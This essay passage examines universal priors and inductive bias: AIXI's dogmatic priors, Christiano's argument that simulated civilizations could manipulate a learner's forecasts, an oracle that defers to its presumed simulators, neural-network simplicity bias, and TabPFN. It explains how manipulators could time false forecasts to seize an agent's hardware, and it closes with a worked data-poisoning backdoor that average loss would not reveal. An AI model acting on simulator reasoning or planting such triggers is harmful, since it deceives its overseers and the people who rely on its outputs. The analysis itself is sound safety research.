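Hutter replies by putting all existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that the learner never faces a short sequence. He says this makes forecasts less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. It does help with machines that nobody has rigged, but a designer could build a machine on which a one-digit program outputs the whole scientific record followed by an absurd continuation. The reply therefore depends on having some way to tell which machines are reasonable.

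Müller tried to find a natural choice of machine. In his example, a rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one with a single extra digit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million digits to imitate the rigged one. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each machine reads a random digit and from then on behaves like some other machine. If the walk settled into a stable distribution, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Müller shows that it doesn't by constructing an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk can move along the chain and never return.

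Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Renaming the output strings by any computable rule maps the set of all universal machines onto itself. A measure of naturalness that respects this symmetry must give each string the same probability as infinitely many others, so that probability must be zero. Smaller sets of machines can have a stable distribution, but renaming their outputs produces another set that could equally well be considered natural. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

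Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his prior could at least be a "gold standard" for practical methods. Sterkenburg objects that any computable forecaster counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given a suitable machine and time limit. Aiming to approximate the universal prior therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simple hypotheses. If the digits fed to the machine come from a coin that lands on one 90% of the time, a program of ten ones has a probability of 0.35 and a program of two zeros only 0.01, so shorter programs are not always more probable. Yet across all suitable machines, the biased coin produces the same collection of universal priors as the fair one. Convergence is guaranteed because every computable hypothesis has some weight, whether or not the simple ones have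 more. This seems right for the long run, but in the short run the weights matter a great deal. Sterkenburg advises designers to think hard about which inductive bias they want, since every computable learner needs one.

### From forecasts to actions

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and return observations and rewards, weighted by the universal prior. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, taking into account what it would learn. Later rewards count for less, and rewards after some fixed lifetime may count for nothing. A policy is a plan for what to do after any history, and its value is its expected reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

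AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but like the agent that never tries the better slot machine, it may never learn what its other actions would have brought. In forecasting, a bad choice of universal Turing machine adds only a limited number of bits to the total loss. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015), the second of whom designed AIXI, ask whether its performance has a similar guarantee and call their results "entirely negative".

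Leike and Hutter consider an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps and two possible actions. They build a machine on which every program starts with *m* extra binary digits, one for each step. If the digit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions at that step before passing them to the rest of the program. For example, an agent that acts only once might expect a reward of 0.9 from going left and 0.2 from going right under the ordinary prior. On the new machine, half the weight is on programs that swap the two actions, so the agent expects 0.55 from either. An agent with a longer lifetime can't use what it learns about a swap at one step to predict the next, because the extra digits are independent. Leike and Hutter call the result the indifference prior, and every policy is optimal under it, including one that picks actions at random.

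This machine is very artificial. All its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime, and the trick fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer assumed.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction is more worrying because it needs much less tampering. Take any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of zero for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary universal prior, using a small number ε:

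weight of the punishing environment = 1/(1 + ε), weight of the ordinary prior = ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.909 and 0.091. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing with probability 0.909 and a value of at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most 0.091. If it obeys, the punishment never comes, and it expects whatever the ordinary prior expects from the policy. As long as that is more than 0.1, obeying is the only optimal action. Suppose the ordinary prior expects 0.11 from doing nothing and 0.9 from some useful plan:

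| Choice | Value if deviation is punished | Value under the ordinary prior | Value under the dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Follow the useful plan | 0 | 0.9 | 0.082 |

The agent does nothing. Under that policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights from 0.909 and 0.091. Any reward after a single deviation would rule out the punishing environment, but the agent never deviates because it expects to be punished.

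This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. It also predicts nearly as well as the original. It gives the original a weight of 0.091, so its total log loss is at most 3.5 bits higher on any sequence of observations. Yet in the table, the agent using it loses nearly 0.8 of the 0.9 it could have had. Low regret in prediction therefore doesn't limit the loss from bad decisions.

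A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail in simple settings, such as by keeping it on a slot machine that pays almost nothing, as long as the average payout is above ε. If the task is to predict binary digits for a reward of 1 each, a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right makes AIXI do worse than random guessing. AIXI does succeed at this task if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of a bad future then doesn't affect its choices. The problem also doesn't arise if the agent looks further and further ahead and considers only environments in which it can always recover from mistakes, but some mistakes in real environments can't be undone.

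### What AIXI is optimal for

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence in 2007. A policy's score is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine to define the prior.

AIXI can score badly on an intelligence measure that uses a different universal machine from its prior. To show this, Leike and Hutter take the first action that some AIXI chooses and build a measure that puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where this action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. That AIXI scores at most 0.001 on this measure, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. They can also keep the measure fixed and bring the agent's score as close as they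 like to the lowest possible by giving it a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy. If the measure uses another machine, a policy that does nothing scores almost as well as any policy can.

AIXI also satisfies a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, but so does every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the first policy forever and punishes the rival once their actions differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

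### Exploration, supervision and restricted machines

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and on average over time, the value of its behavior approaches the best still achievable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. This standard counts only what is still achievable, so an agent that falls into a trap where every action earns nothing is behaving optimally from then on. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to explore even when it expects the actions to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For an agent that can do irreversible damage, this may be worse than dogmatism, and some designers prefer to make agents pessimistic instead.

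Human operators can also do the exploring, by overriding the agent's controls during a supervised learning phase and making it try actions it would have avoided. In the example above, a single forced deviation followed by a reward would rule out the punishing environment. This works well for feared punishments that the operators know about and can safely test. It doesn't work for an environment that starts punishing deviations only after the supervision ends, because nothing observed during supervision is evidence against it. Operators also can't test the hypothesis that blowing up the sun would have wonderful results. A learning phase can improve a reasonable prior, but the designer still has to start with one that gives such hypotheses little weight.

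The remaining option is to restrict the machine by picking a reference machine and accepting only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with a short interpreter. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior's machine needs *m* extra digits to imitate the reference machine. It is much less effective against dogmatism. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra digits to imitate the reference machine. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the reference machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter also point out that the restriction just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

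Nobody is likely to build a dogmatic machine by accident. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes every departure from a policy is about as long as one that rewards every departure, so their effects on the agent's expected reward should roughly cancel. That is a good reason to use an ordinary language, but it depends on a judgment about which hypotheses deserve equal weight. That judgment doesn't follow from universality, and people have disagreed about such judgments since Laplace.

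### "Not an arbitrary choice"

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The group includes Legg and Hutter, and most of its members work at Google DeepMind. They say that AIXI's use of the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles in the mathematics of program length. They also say that AIXI automatically solves the problem of how much to explore, because actions that reduce its uncertainty have a high expected reward.

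These statements are true in a limited sense. First principles support giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and perhaps giving more to those with shorter programs, but they don't determine which machine should be used to measure the length. AIXI explores as much as its prior makes worthwhile, but under a dogmatic prior that can mean not exploring at all. Genewein and colleagues carefully state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under its prior, but the dogmatic agent that does nothing is also optimal in this sense under its own prior.

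Their list of shortcomings comes closer to Leike and Hutter's view. They note that people often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but grant that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They also raise the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong goal for a system that has to be useful in this one. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model on it as an approximate universal predictor. The people who select the data would then largely make the choice that the universal prior leaves open.

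## The argument that a universal prior could be manipulated from within

A designer can avoid rigged machines by measuring program length in an ordinary programming language. But some programs that are short in any such language may simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these inhabitants could influence the forecasts of a learner in another universe if the learner uses the universal prior, and that they might have reason to. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign".

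### How the manipulation would work

The argument starts from the claim that a very short program can simulate a universe with life in it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write short code have written its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading out data would together take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Nobody knows whether life would evolve from such a small pattern, but the universal prior does not penalize slow programs, so the simulation can run for as long as evolution takes.

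A program that simulates a universe affects the learner's forecasts only through the string it outputs, so it must specify which part of that universe to read, such as one cell every million steps. Inhabitants who had worked out their universe's physics could guess which places have short descriptions, such as the cells that were on at the beginning. If they controlled those places, they would control the output of the programs that read them.

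Some inhabitants might want this control because a learner in another universe is using the prior to make an important decision. In Xu's example, the learner has to forecast which program somebody should write and run next, and the inhabitants could steer the forecast towards a program that recreates them in the learner's world. Most civilizations may have no interest in doing so, but if one in 1,000 does, the weight falls only by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

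The inhabitants first have to forecast well for the learner to believe them. They would simulate other universes and find a learner that is about to make such a decision. They would then write out its past observations in the places they expect a program to read, followed by the continuation they want the learner to expect. The output matches the learner's data until the decision, so Bayes' rule does not reduce the program's weight relative to a true description of the world.

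Xu argues that a program that is right for years and then wrong need not be longer than one that is always right. The false forecast needs no code of its own, because it results from the inhabitants' plans, which result from the laws of their universe. The argument therefore depends on whether the manipulators' program is shorter than the shortest program that is always right.

### The comparison in bits

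Suppose the learner's data come from a camera. Charlie Steiner, who compared the two kinds of program in 2022, estimates that a direct description of the Earth would take about 10^51 bits just to list the states of its electrons. The shortest honest program is therefore more likely to simulate the whole universe from its beginning, using laws that may take only a few hundred bits. It then has to find the camera in that simulation and turn its physical state into digits.

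The manipulators choose a place that is easy to describe, so they save most of the cost of finding the camera. But they also have to divide their influence among all the learners they want to reach. If they give equal weight to 2^90 different strings, each string costs them 90 bits. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Cost in bits | Honest program | Manipulators with 2^90 targets | Manipulators with 2^140 targets |
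|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Finding the place and reading it | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Inhabitants try to manipulate (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 | 10 |
| Inhabitants control the place (1 in a million) | – | 20 | 20 |
| Picking this learner among the targets | – | 90 | 140 |
| Total | 600 | 560 | 610 |

With 2^90 targets, the manipulators' program is 40 bits shorter and outweighs the honest one by about a trillion to one. With 2^140 targets, it is 10 bits longer and gets about 0.1% of the weight. Since each bit doubles or halves the odds, small errors in these guesses can reverse the conclusion.

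Xu gives two reasons why the number of targets may be fairly small. Manipulators can ignore learners whose universal Turing machine makes the manipulators' own universe complicated. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a favourable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Manipulators can also ignore unimportant decisions, which saves another 10 bits if one decision in 1,000 is important.

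Steiner adds that the danger depends on how many similar computers use the prior. If only one computer in the universe uses it, the manipulators can specify that computer with a short description, while the honest program needs a longer one to distinguish it from all the others like it. If every similar computer uses the prior, both need descriptions of about the same length to specify one, and the manipulators lose their advantage. On this reasoning, the prior is least reliable for a rare decision with enormous consequences.

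### Why Wyeth changed position

Cole Wyeth once thought that the universal prior would handle this possibility correctly. If its forecasts gave simulators significant weight, then people should too, and there would be no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives up this defence because the prior does not account for being used by a learner. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud. An honest program therefore has to be long enough to specify a robot's sensors in full. Manipulators care only about decision makers, so their programs can leave out most of that specification.

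The learner's designer knows that the data are going to a learner, and the prior leaves this knowledge out. This is a defect regardless of the details of anyone's estimates. But it shows only that manipulators have some advantage, which their disadvantages may outweigh.

Wyeth lists many conditions that this kind of manipulation would have to meet. The manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations. Its inhabitants have to care strongly about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't easily predict. The learner also has to be able to work out roughly what the manipulators want. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

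Each important moment that passes without an intervention is also evidence against programs that would have intervened then. Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, points out that simulators could stop a simulation after intervening and start a new one that matches the learner's history so far. Wyeth answers that a program also has to specify the moment of intervention, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. The learner should eventually stop expecting interventions, but its forecasts could be distorted for many years before then.

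### What the manipulators can know

Inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which parts of it the program reads. In an exchange with Christiano, one critic argued that this makes it almost impossible to control the output deliberately, because for every program that outputs a 1 in some situation there is an equally long one that outputs a 0. Christiano replied that a reversed reading rule puts the honest program at just as much of a disadvantage. The inhabitants can also write their message in many places, and they need to be right about only a small share of the programs that contain them.

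The critic's better objection was that a program could search simulated universes for important decisions and output the data behind them without involving any inhabitants. It would make the same saving as the manipulators, and nobody behind it would have a motive to deceive. The critic roughly estimated that this program would take 30 bits and the manipulators' route 96, which would leave the manipulators with almost no weight. Christiano thought it extremely likely that a signal built by inhabitants would be easier to specify than "an important decision". Neither had written the programs, so their disagreement rests on intuition about program lengths.

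The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate a learner that uses it. The inhabitants can simulate learners that use practical approximations, but a practical approximation has to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe for billions of years is extremely slow. So the inhabitants may be unable to simulate any prior that they could influence.

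Steiner had suggested a way around part of this problem. The inhabitants need to simulate the learner's universe only until the learner first consults the prior, since they need only its past data. After that they can follow each possible answer separately, which takes one extra bit for each digit of the answer. Honest programs need the same extra bits, because no program can calculate the answers. Steiner accepts the argument because this works for a learner with access to the true prior, but considers it a curiosity for AI safety because such a learner is imaginary.

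The reply to nostalgebraist is that influencing a real learner does not require a full simulation of it. An expert advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. This is plausible, but the argument then depends on such guesses being precise enough to match years of camera data, and nobody has shown that they would be.

### Few errors in total

The universal prior's regret bound holds whether or not anyone manipulates the prior. In the invented example, the honest program is 600 bits long, so the learner's total loss can exceed that program's by at most about 600 bits. If the program forecasts every digit with certainty, the learner gives the true digit a probability of one half or less at most 600 times. Over a trillion forecasts, that is fewer than one in a billion.

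When manipulators with 2^90 targets make their false forecast, the learner assigns the true digit a probability of about one in a trillion. Its loss on that digit is 40 bits, and the weight of the manipulators' program then falls to zero. The bound allows 15 errors of this size.

Fifteen errors hardly matter for a learner scored on its average accuracy, but they matter for an agent if the manipulators can choose when the errors happen. If one false forecast leads the agent to run a program that takes over its hardware, its accuracy the rest of the time can't undo the damage. In the discussion below Wyeth's article, a defender of the prior cites the error bound as a reason to trust it. A critic replies that a program with its own goals can stay well within the bound by waiting for the right moment, and offers perhaps $400 for a good explanation of why the bound rules this out.

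The critic also mentions false forecasts about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. If the manipulators forecast disaster from the agent's best action, the agent avoids that action and never tests the forecast, so the manipulators' program keeps its weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has the same effect, but in the manipulators' case nobody has tampered with the machine.

### An oracle that suspects it is in a simulation

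A similar argument works without the universal prior. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a distant superintelligence that simulates many copies of an AI. The AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so the simulations change which environment it considers most likely. If the AI's goals refer to whatever causes its sense data, such as programmers typing at a keyboard, the superintelligence can try to take the programmers' place.

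Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Humanity must decide whether to fight an alien civilization or accept its unjust demands, and asks the oracle which choice the president will approve of in ten years. Ordinary reasoning favors war. But simulating an oracle at a turning point in history takes few resources, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore expects them to show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, so it answers that the president will approve of giving in.

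Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities when decisions in the real world have much larger consequences than simulated ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oracle is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation where giving in gains 1 unit, while giving in in the real world loses a million units. The forecast of approval is 99.9%, but giving in has an expected loss of about 999 units, so an agent that maximizes expected value would refuse.

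Many commenters doubted that an oracle could infer anything about its simulators' values, since a simulation could have any purpose. Matolcsi agrees that this step is speculative, but replies that a little information is enough. All possible simulators would also benefit if humanity handed power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. This makes the argument more general than Christiano's, but no better supported, because it relies on guesses about how often civilizations run such simulations instead of guesses about program lengths.

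*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* warns that weighting by stakes would also require the designer to specify which parts of the universe are important before the learner has learned anything about it. If the specification overvalues some useless region of space, manipulators could give their copies of Earth access to that region and so regain their influence. A commenter adds that an agent could learn its values by watching a human teacher, but then manipulators could corrupt its forecasts about the teacher.

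### Runtime penalties and other repairs

One obvious fix is to penalize slow programs. A speed prior adds a penalty based on the logarithm of a program's running time, roughly 1 bit for each doubling. A simulation that takes 10^120 steps would get an extra penalty of about 400 bits. Xu thinks this could remove much of the manipulators' weight, because their universe has to run until they have evolved, understood their physics and simulated other worlds.

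The penalty also applies to the program that correctly models the learner's world, since that program simulates a universe too. A learner with a strict time limit may have to exclude the true laws of its own world and rely on fast approximations. That need not be a problem, since most sciences also work with approximations, but the learner's best hypothesis then no longer describes what is really there.

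Manipulation might survive the penalty as well. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that a program could reason abstractly about what the manipulators would probably do instead of simulating them step by step, and that such reasoning can be both short and fast. A commenter asks how the program could know which digits to output without simulating the manipulators, and nobody in the discussion answers. Xu also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain slower ones. For example, searching for any neural network that does a task may be quicker than searching for a fast one, and the network it finds could have aims of its own.

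A reviewer of Xu's article thinks the repair should change how an agent states its hypotheses, rather than address runtime. On this view, an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to estimate what typical simulators want. Any powerful agent needs the preference for simplicity, and it would be unwise to count on an agent being too weak to reason about simulators.

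A prior could instead let hypotheses refer to "the data that a copy of this program receives" using few bits. If this reduced the number of bits the honest program needs to find and read the camera from 200 to 50, its total would fall to 450 bits, and it would outweigh the manipulators' 560-bit program by 110 bits. But other civilizations could then run copies of the learner and feed them the same data. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that these copies might even be on real planets that a civilization maintains like zoos, with hidden machines that intervene at the right moment. If there are more zoos than natural Earths, a learner that counts its copies will predict the intervention.

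Xu also considers choosing the universal Turing machine at random, based on precise details of history. Manipulators would then have to simulate that history in detail to know whether the chosen machine gives them an advantage, which might take too much computation to be worthwhile. The idea fails if they can run such simulations with little computation, or if civilizations that benefit from different machines agree to share the influence. It also leaves to chance a choice that determines most of the learner's early forecasts.

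## Neural networks whose priors come from architecture and training data

The universal prior can't be computed, and most learning systems in use today are neural networks, whose designers never write down a prior at all. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. Large networks can usually fit the same data with an enormous number of different functions, so the data alone doesn't determine which one training finds. The tendency of training to find some of these functions rather than others is called inductive bias, and it acts as a prior.

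Part of a neural network's prior comes from its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights, which make some functions much more likely than others before any data arrive. If the network has already been trained on other data, that training also affects how it generalizes from new data.

### The functions that random weights produce

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the first kind of bias. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 128 binary digits describe such a function completely, and there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had 10 layers of 40 units, enough to express any of these functions.

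They drew the weights from a bell curve 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A function's prior probability is the share of draws that produce it. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice. Instead, simple functions came up again and again. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts how many different "words" it takes to build a string. A string of 128 zeros scores low, and a string of coin tosses scores high. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity *K*:

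P(*f*) ∝ 2^(−*K*)

The universal prior has the same form, but uses the length of the shortest program instead of the compressor's score. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) had already reported the pattern in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They also considered other measures of complexity, such as the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function. Mingard and colleagues say the choice of measure makes little difference.

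Nobody chose this prior over functions. It follows from the bell curve over weights, which strongly favors some functions over others even though it looks neutral. In the same way, a flat prior on the values of the 100 machines strongly favored some values of the sum of their squares. That hidden effect ruined the estimate, but in neural networks it helps with generalization.

The rate of halving matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The two effects cancel, so the network gave each level of complexity about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together have about a million times the weight of those with 20 bits, and a learner would nearly always find a complicated function that happened to fit.

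### What happens when the bias is weaker

In earlier experiments, researchers could hardly change the bias toward simple functions, so they could not show that it was responsible for good generalization. Mingard and colleagues used a type of unit for which drawing the weights from a wider normal distribution weakens the bias, and they compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. Even at 8, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability, but complex functions were so much more numerous that most draws produced one.

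They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. When the true function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. It usually found a function simpler than the true one, while the other network usually found a more complex one. Both did poorly on very complex functions. A third learner, which picked at random from all the functions that fit, did no better than chance.

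A comparison with Bayes' rule suggests that the prior, rather than the training algorithm, explains most of this. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of fitting 64 random examples. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the examples. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions their trained networks found.

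They saw similar behavior with 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution increased the errors. When they mislabeled a quarter or half of the training images, which makes the function to be learned more complex, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank. They could not calculate the likelihoods for images, so this part of the argument relies on the resemblance to the small case. They also limit their claim to why large networks generalize at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training algorithm introduces.

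### The no-free-lunch theorem

The three learners do equally badly when averaged over all 2^128 functions. This is an example of a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose every function is equally likely, and a learner has seen the answers for 64 inputs. For any other input, exactly half of the functions that fit those answers output yes and half output no, so the learner is wrong half the time whatever it predicts. A learner that beats chance on some functions must therefore do worse than chance on others.

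The theorem applies the principle of indifference to whole functions, which prevents learning just as applying it to whole sequences of coin tosses did. A learner has to favour some functions over others to generalize.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem may not significantly limit machine learning in practice, because real problems are nothing like random draws from all possible functions. Almost all long strings are incompressible, but the data people want to learn from are highly structured. Goldblum and colleagues hold that neural networks' biases suit this structure well, and that a preference for low complexity is enough to learn from low-complexity data.

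Sterkenburg doubts that a general preference for simplicity can explain so much. Forecasts correspond to codes, as in minimum description length (MDL), so every computable learner prefers what is simple by some measure. Advice to prefer simplicity rules out no computable learner until someone specifies which measures count.

For example, take a fixed string of 128 coin tosses. Before measuring a function's complexity, reverse its answer wherever the string has a 1. By this measure, the string itself is the simplest function, and "always answer no" is among the most complex. A learner that favored functions that are simple by this measure would fail on most ordinary problems. The invariance theorem does not rule the measure out, because the interpreter would have to contain the string. The theorem therefore allows a difference of a little over 128 bits, which is as long as a full description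 of any of these functions.

Goldblum and colleagues' observation survives this objection if one reads it as a claim about the world. Ordinary compressors do shrink most of the data that people collect, and networks favour similar regularities, which is a good reason to use networks. But people learned this from data, so it cannot justify a prior that is supposed to hold before any data. The observation also concerns typical problems, and when several simple functions fit the data and differ only in situations the data don't cover, a general preference for simplicity does little to help predict which one the network will compute. Sterkenburg thinks Mingard and colleagues' finding may be significant, but only as the start of an inquiry into which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

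### A prior written as a data generator

Designers can also give a network a prior by choosing its training data. Suppose a program picks a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, and prints a series of tosses. A network is trained on millions of these series to predict the next toss with the lowest possible log loss. Among the series that start with a head, 52% have a head next, so the best forecast after one head is 52%. The learner with equal prior weights got the same figure from Bayes' rule. The network reaches it without calculating a posterior, because the prior is already in the program that prints the series.

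TabPFN applies this idea to tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient and a last column for the diagnosis, which is blank for new patients. TabPFN reads the whole table and fills in the blanks in one pass, without changing its weights. It learned to do this from about 100 million artificial tables, and Hollmann and colleagues call the program that generates these tables their prior. Its main choices are:

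| Feature of the artificial table | How the generator chooses it |
|---|---|
| Number of variables | At random on a logarithmic scale, between two limits |
| Which variables affect which | A random causal graph in which a few variables have many links; separate pieces produce irrelevant columns |
| Form of each effect | Small random neural networks, decision trees or sorting into categories |
| Noise | A random error from a bell curve at every link |
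| Visible columns | A random selection of the variables, with one as the target |
| Imperfections | Distorted scales, rounded values and missing entries |

The first row contains the only choice that resembles an objective prior. A logarithmic scale gives graphs with 10 to 20 variables the same weight as graphs with 20 to 40, just as Jaynes's 1/*r* prior gives equal weight to each doubling of an unknown rate. But Hollmann and colleagues chose the ranges and sampling methods to cover the situations they expected to find in real tables, rather than deriving the scale from symmetry or ignorance. This makes TabPFN's prior subjective, although it expresses a research team's expectations about tables in general and requires no input from an expert on a particular table.

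Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, the next best method at default settings, averaged 0.752, or 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. TabPFN's lead was smaller when the task was to predict numbers, at 0.923 to 0.872 with default settings. They still expected other methods to do better on larger tables and on very non-smooth relationships.

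Later versions have relaxed the size limits, partly through changes to the prior. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model that handles up to a million rows and, in a single pass, outperformed every other model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. An earlier version had struggled with rapid oscillations, so the company added better examples of them to the generator. It also added tables with spatial structure, tables whose rows are ordered in time, and tasks that require extrapolation. According to Prior Labs' *Changelog*, TabPFN-3.5 followed in September 2026 and accepts text and up to 20,000 columns. Kong (2026) reports in *Mitra-v2* that Amazon's rival model leads the single models on TabArena after its developers widened their mix of synthetic data.

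Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because it gave bad estimates, and the designers of these models likewise revise their priors when the results are poor, but with far more test cases. A prior revised this way may come to fit the benchmarks better than it fits users' own tables. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Models with priors of this kind predicted best as a family, but decision trees and carefully tuned ordinary networks remained competitive, and often did better when time or computing resources were limited.

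*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the prior also determines how confident the forecasts are. If the generator rarely produces extreme values, TabPFN may give them too little probability in a real table, and a user who sees only the forecast cannot easily detect this.

### Training on data from universal machines

A broader generator would produce every computable pattern. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of universal Turing machines, limiting the programs' length and running time. As those limits rose, a network that learned the data perfectly would come closer to the universal prior's forecasts. They concluded that such data help networks learn general prediction strategies. Their method comes closer to an objective prior than any other in this area, but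 the designer still has to choose the machine and the limits.

Real networks learn their training data imperfectly, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a network with a small average error can still do very badly on a rare task. Suppose a task has a prior weight of one in a million and always begins with an opening that hardly any other task produces. An exact Bayesian learner loses at most about 20 bits on it in total. Suppose also that a network forecasts exactly like the Bayesian learner, except that it gives a probability of one half for each of the 10,000 digits after this opening. Because the opening is so rare, this mistake raises the network's average loss over the training mix by only about 0.01 bits. But if each digit follows with certainty from the ones before, the network loses 10,000 bits on the task itself.

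Li and Teng prove that this is close to the worst case, in which the extra error on a task is proportional to the network's average shortfall divided by the task's prior weight. The average extra error across tasks, weighted by their prior weights, stays about as small as the shortfall. A network can therefore score very well on broad benchmarks and still fail completely on a rare task. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks have such gaps, but it supports adding synthetic data for rare tasks that matter. Raising the weight in this example to one in a thousand would cut the possible extra error from about 10,000 bits to about 10.

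*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal learner for such data when the universal machine that produced them is unknown. The learner starts with a prior over universal priors and updates it as it sees more data, which would let the data help choose the machine. But no computer can run this learner either, and the prior over machines also needs justifying.

### Who sets the prior

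None of these systems uses Jeffreys's rule or a reference prior. For a network that starts from random weights, engineers set the prior when they choose the architecture and the spread of those weights, though they often don't think of this as choosing a prior. For a pretrained model, the prior also depends on the mix of training data. In Li and Teng's idealized account, a task's prior probability is its share of that mix, so if a developer doubles the share, the model needs one less bit of evidence to recognize the task.

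Anyone else who can add to the data has some of the same power. Suppose an attacker plants one document in every million, each containing an odd phrase followed by a false instruction, and the phrase appears in only one in a billion ordinary documents. Planted documents then outnumber ordinary ones containing the phrase by a thousand to one, so an exact Bayesian learner that reads the phrase assigns about 99.9% probability to the false instruction coming next. The planted documents raise the learner's loss on each ordinary document by little more than a millionth of a bit, so the developer would find it almost impossible to detect the attack from average loss. A real network might learn such a rare pattern less reliably. Still, the attacker needs only access to the training data, whereas Christiano's simulated civilizations would need the programs that produce them to be short enough to outweigh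 competing programs.

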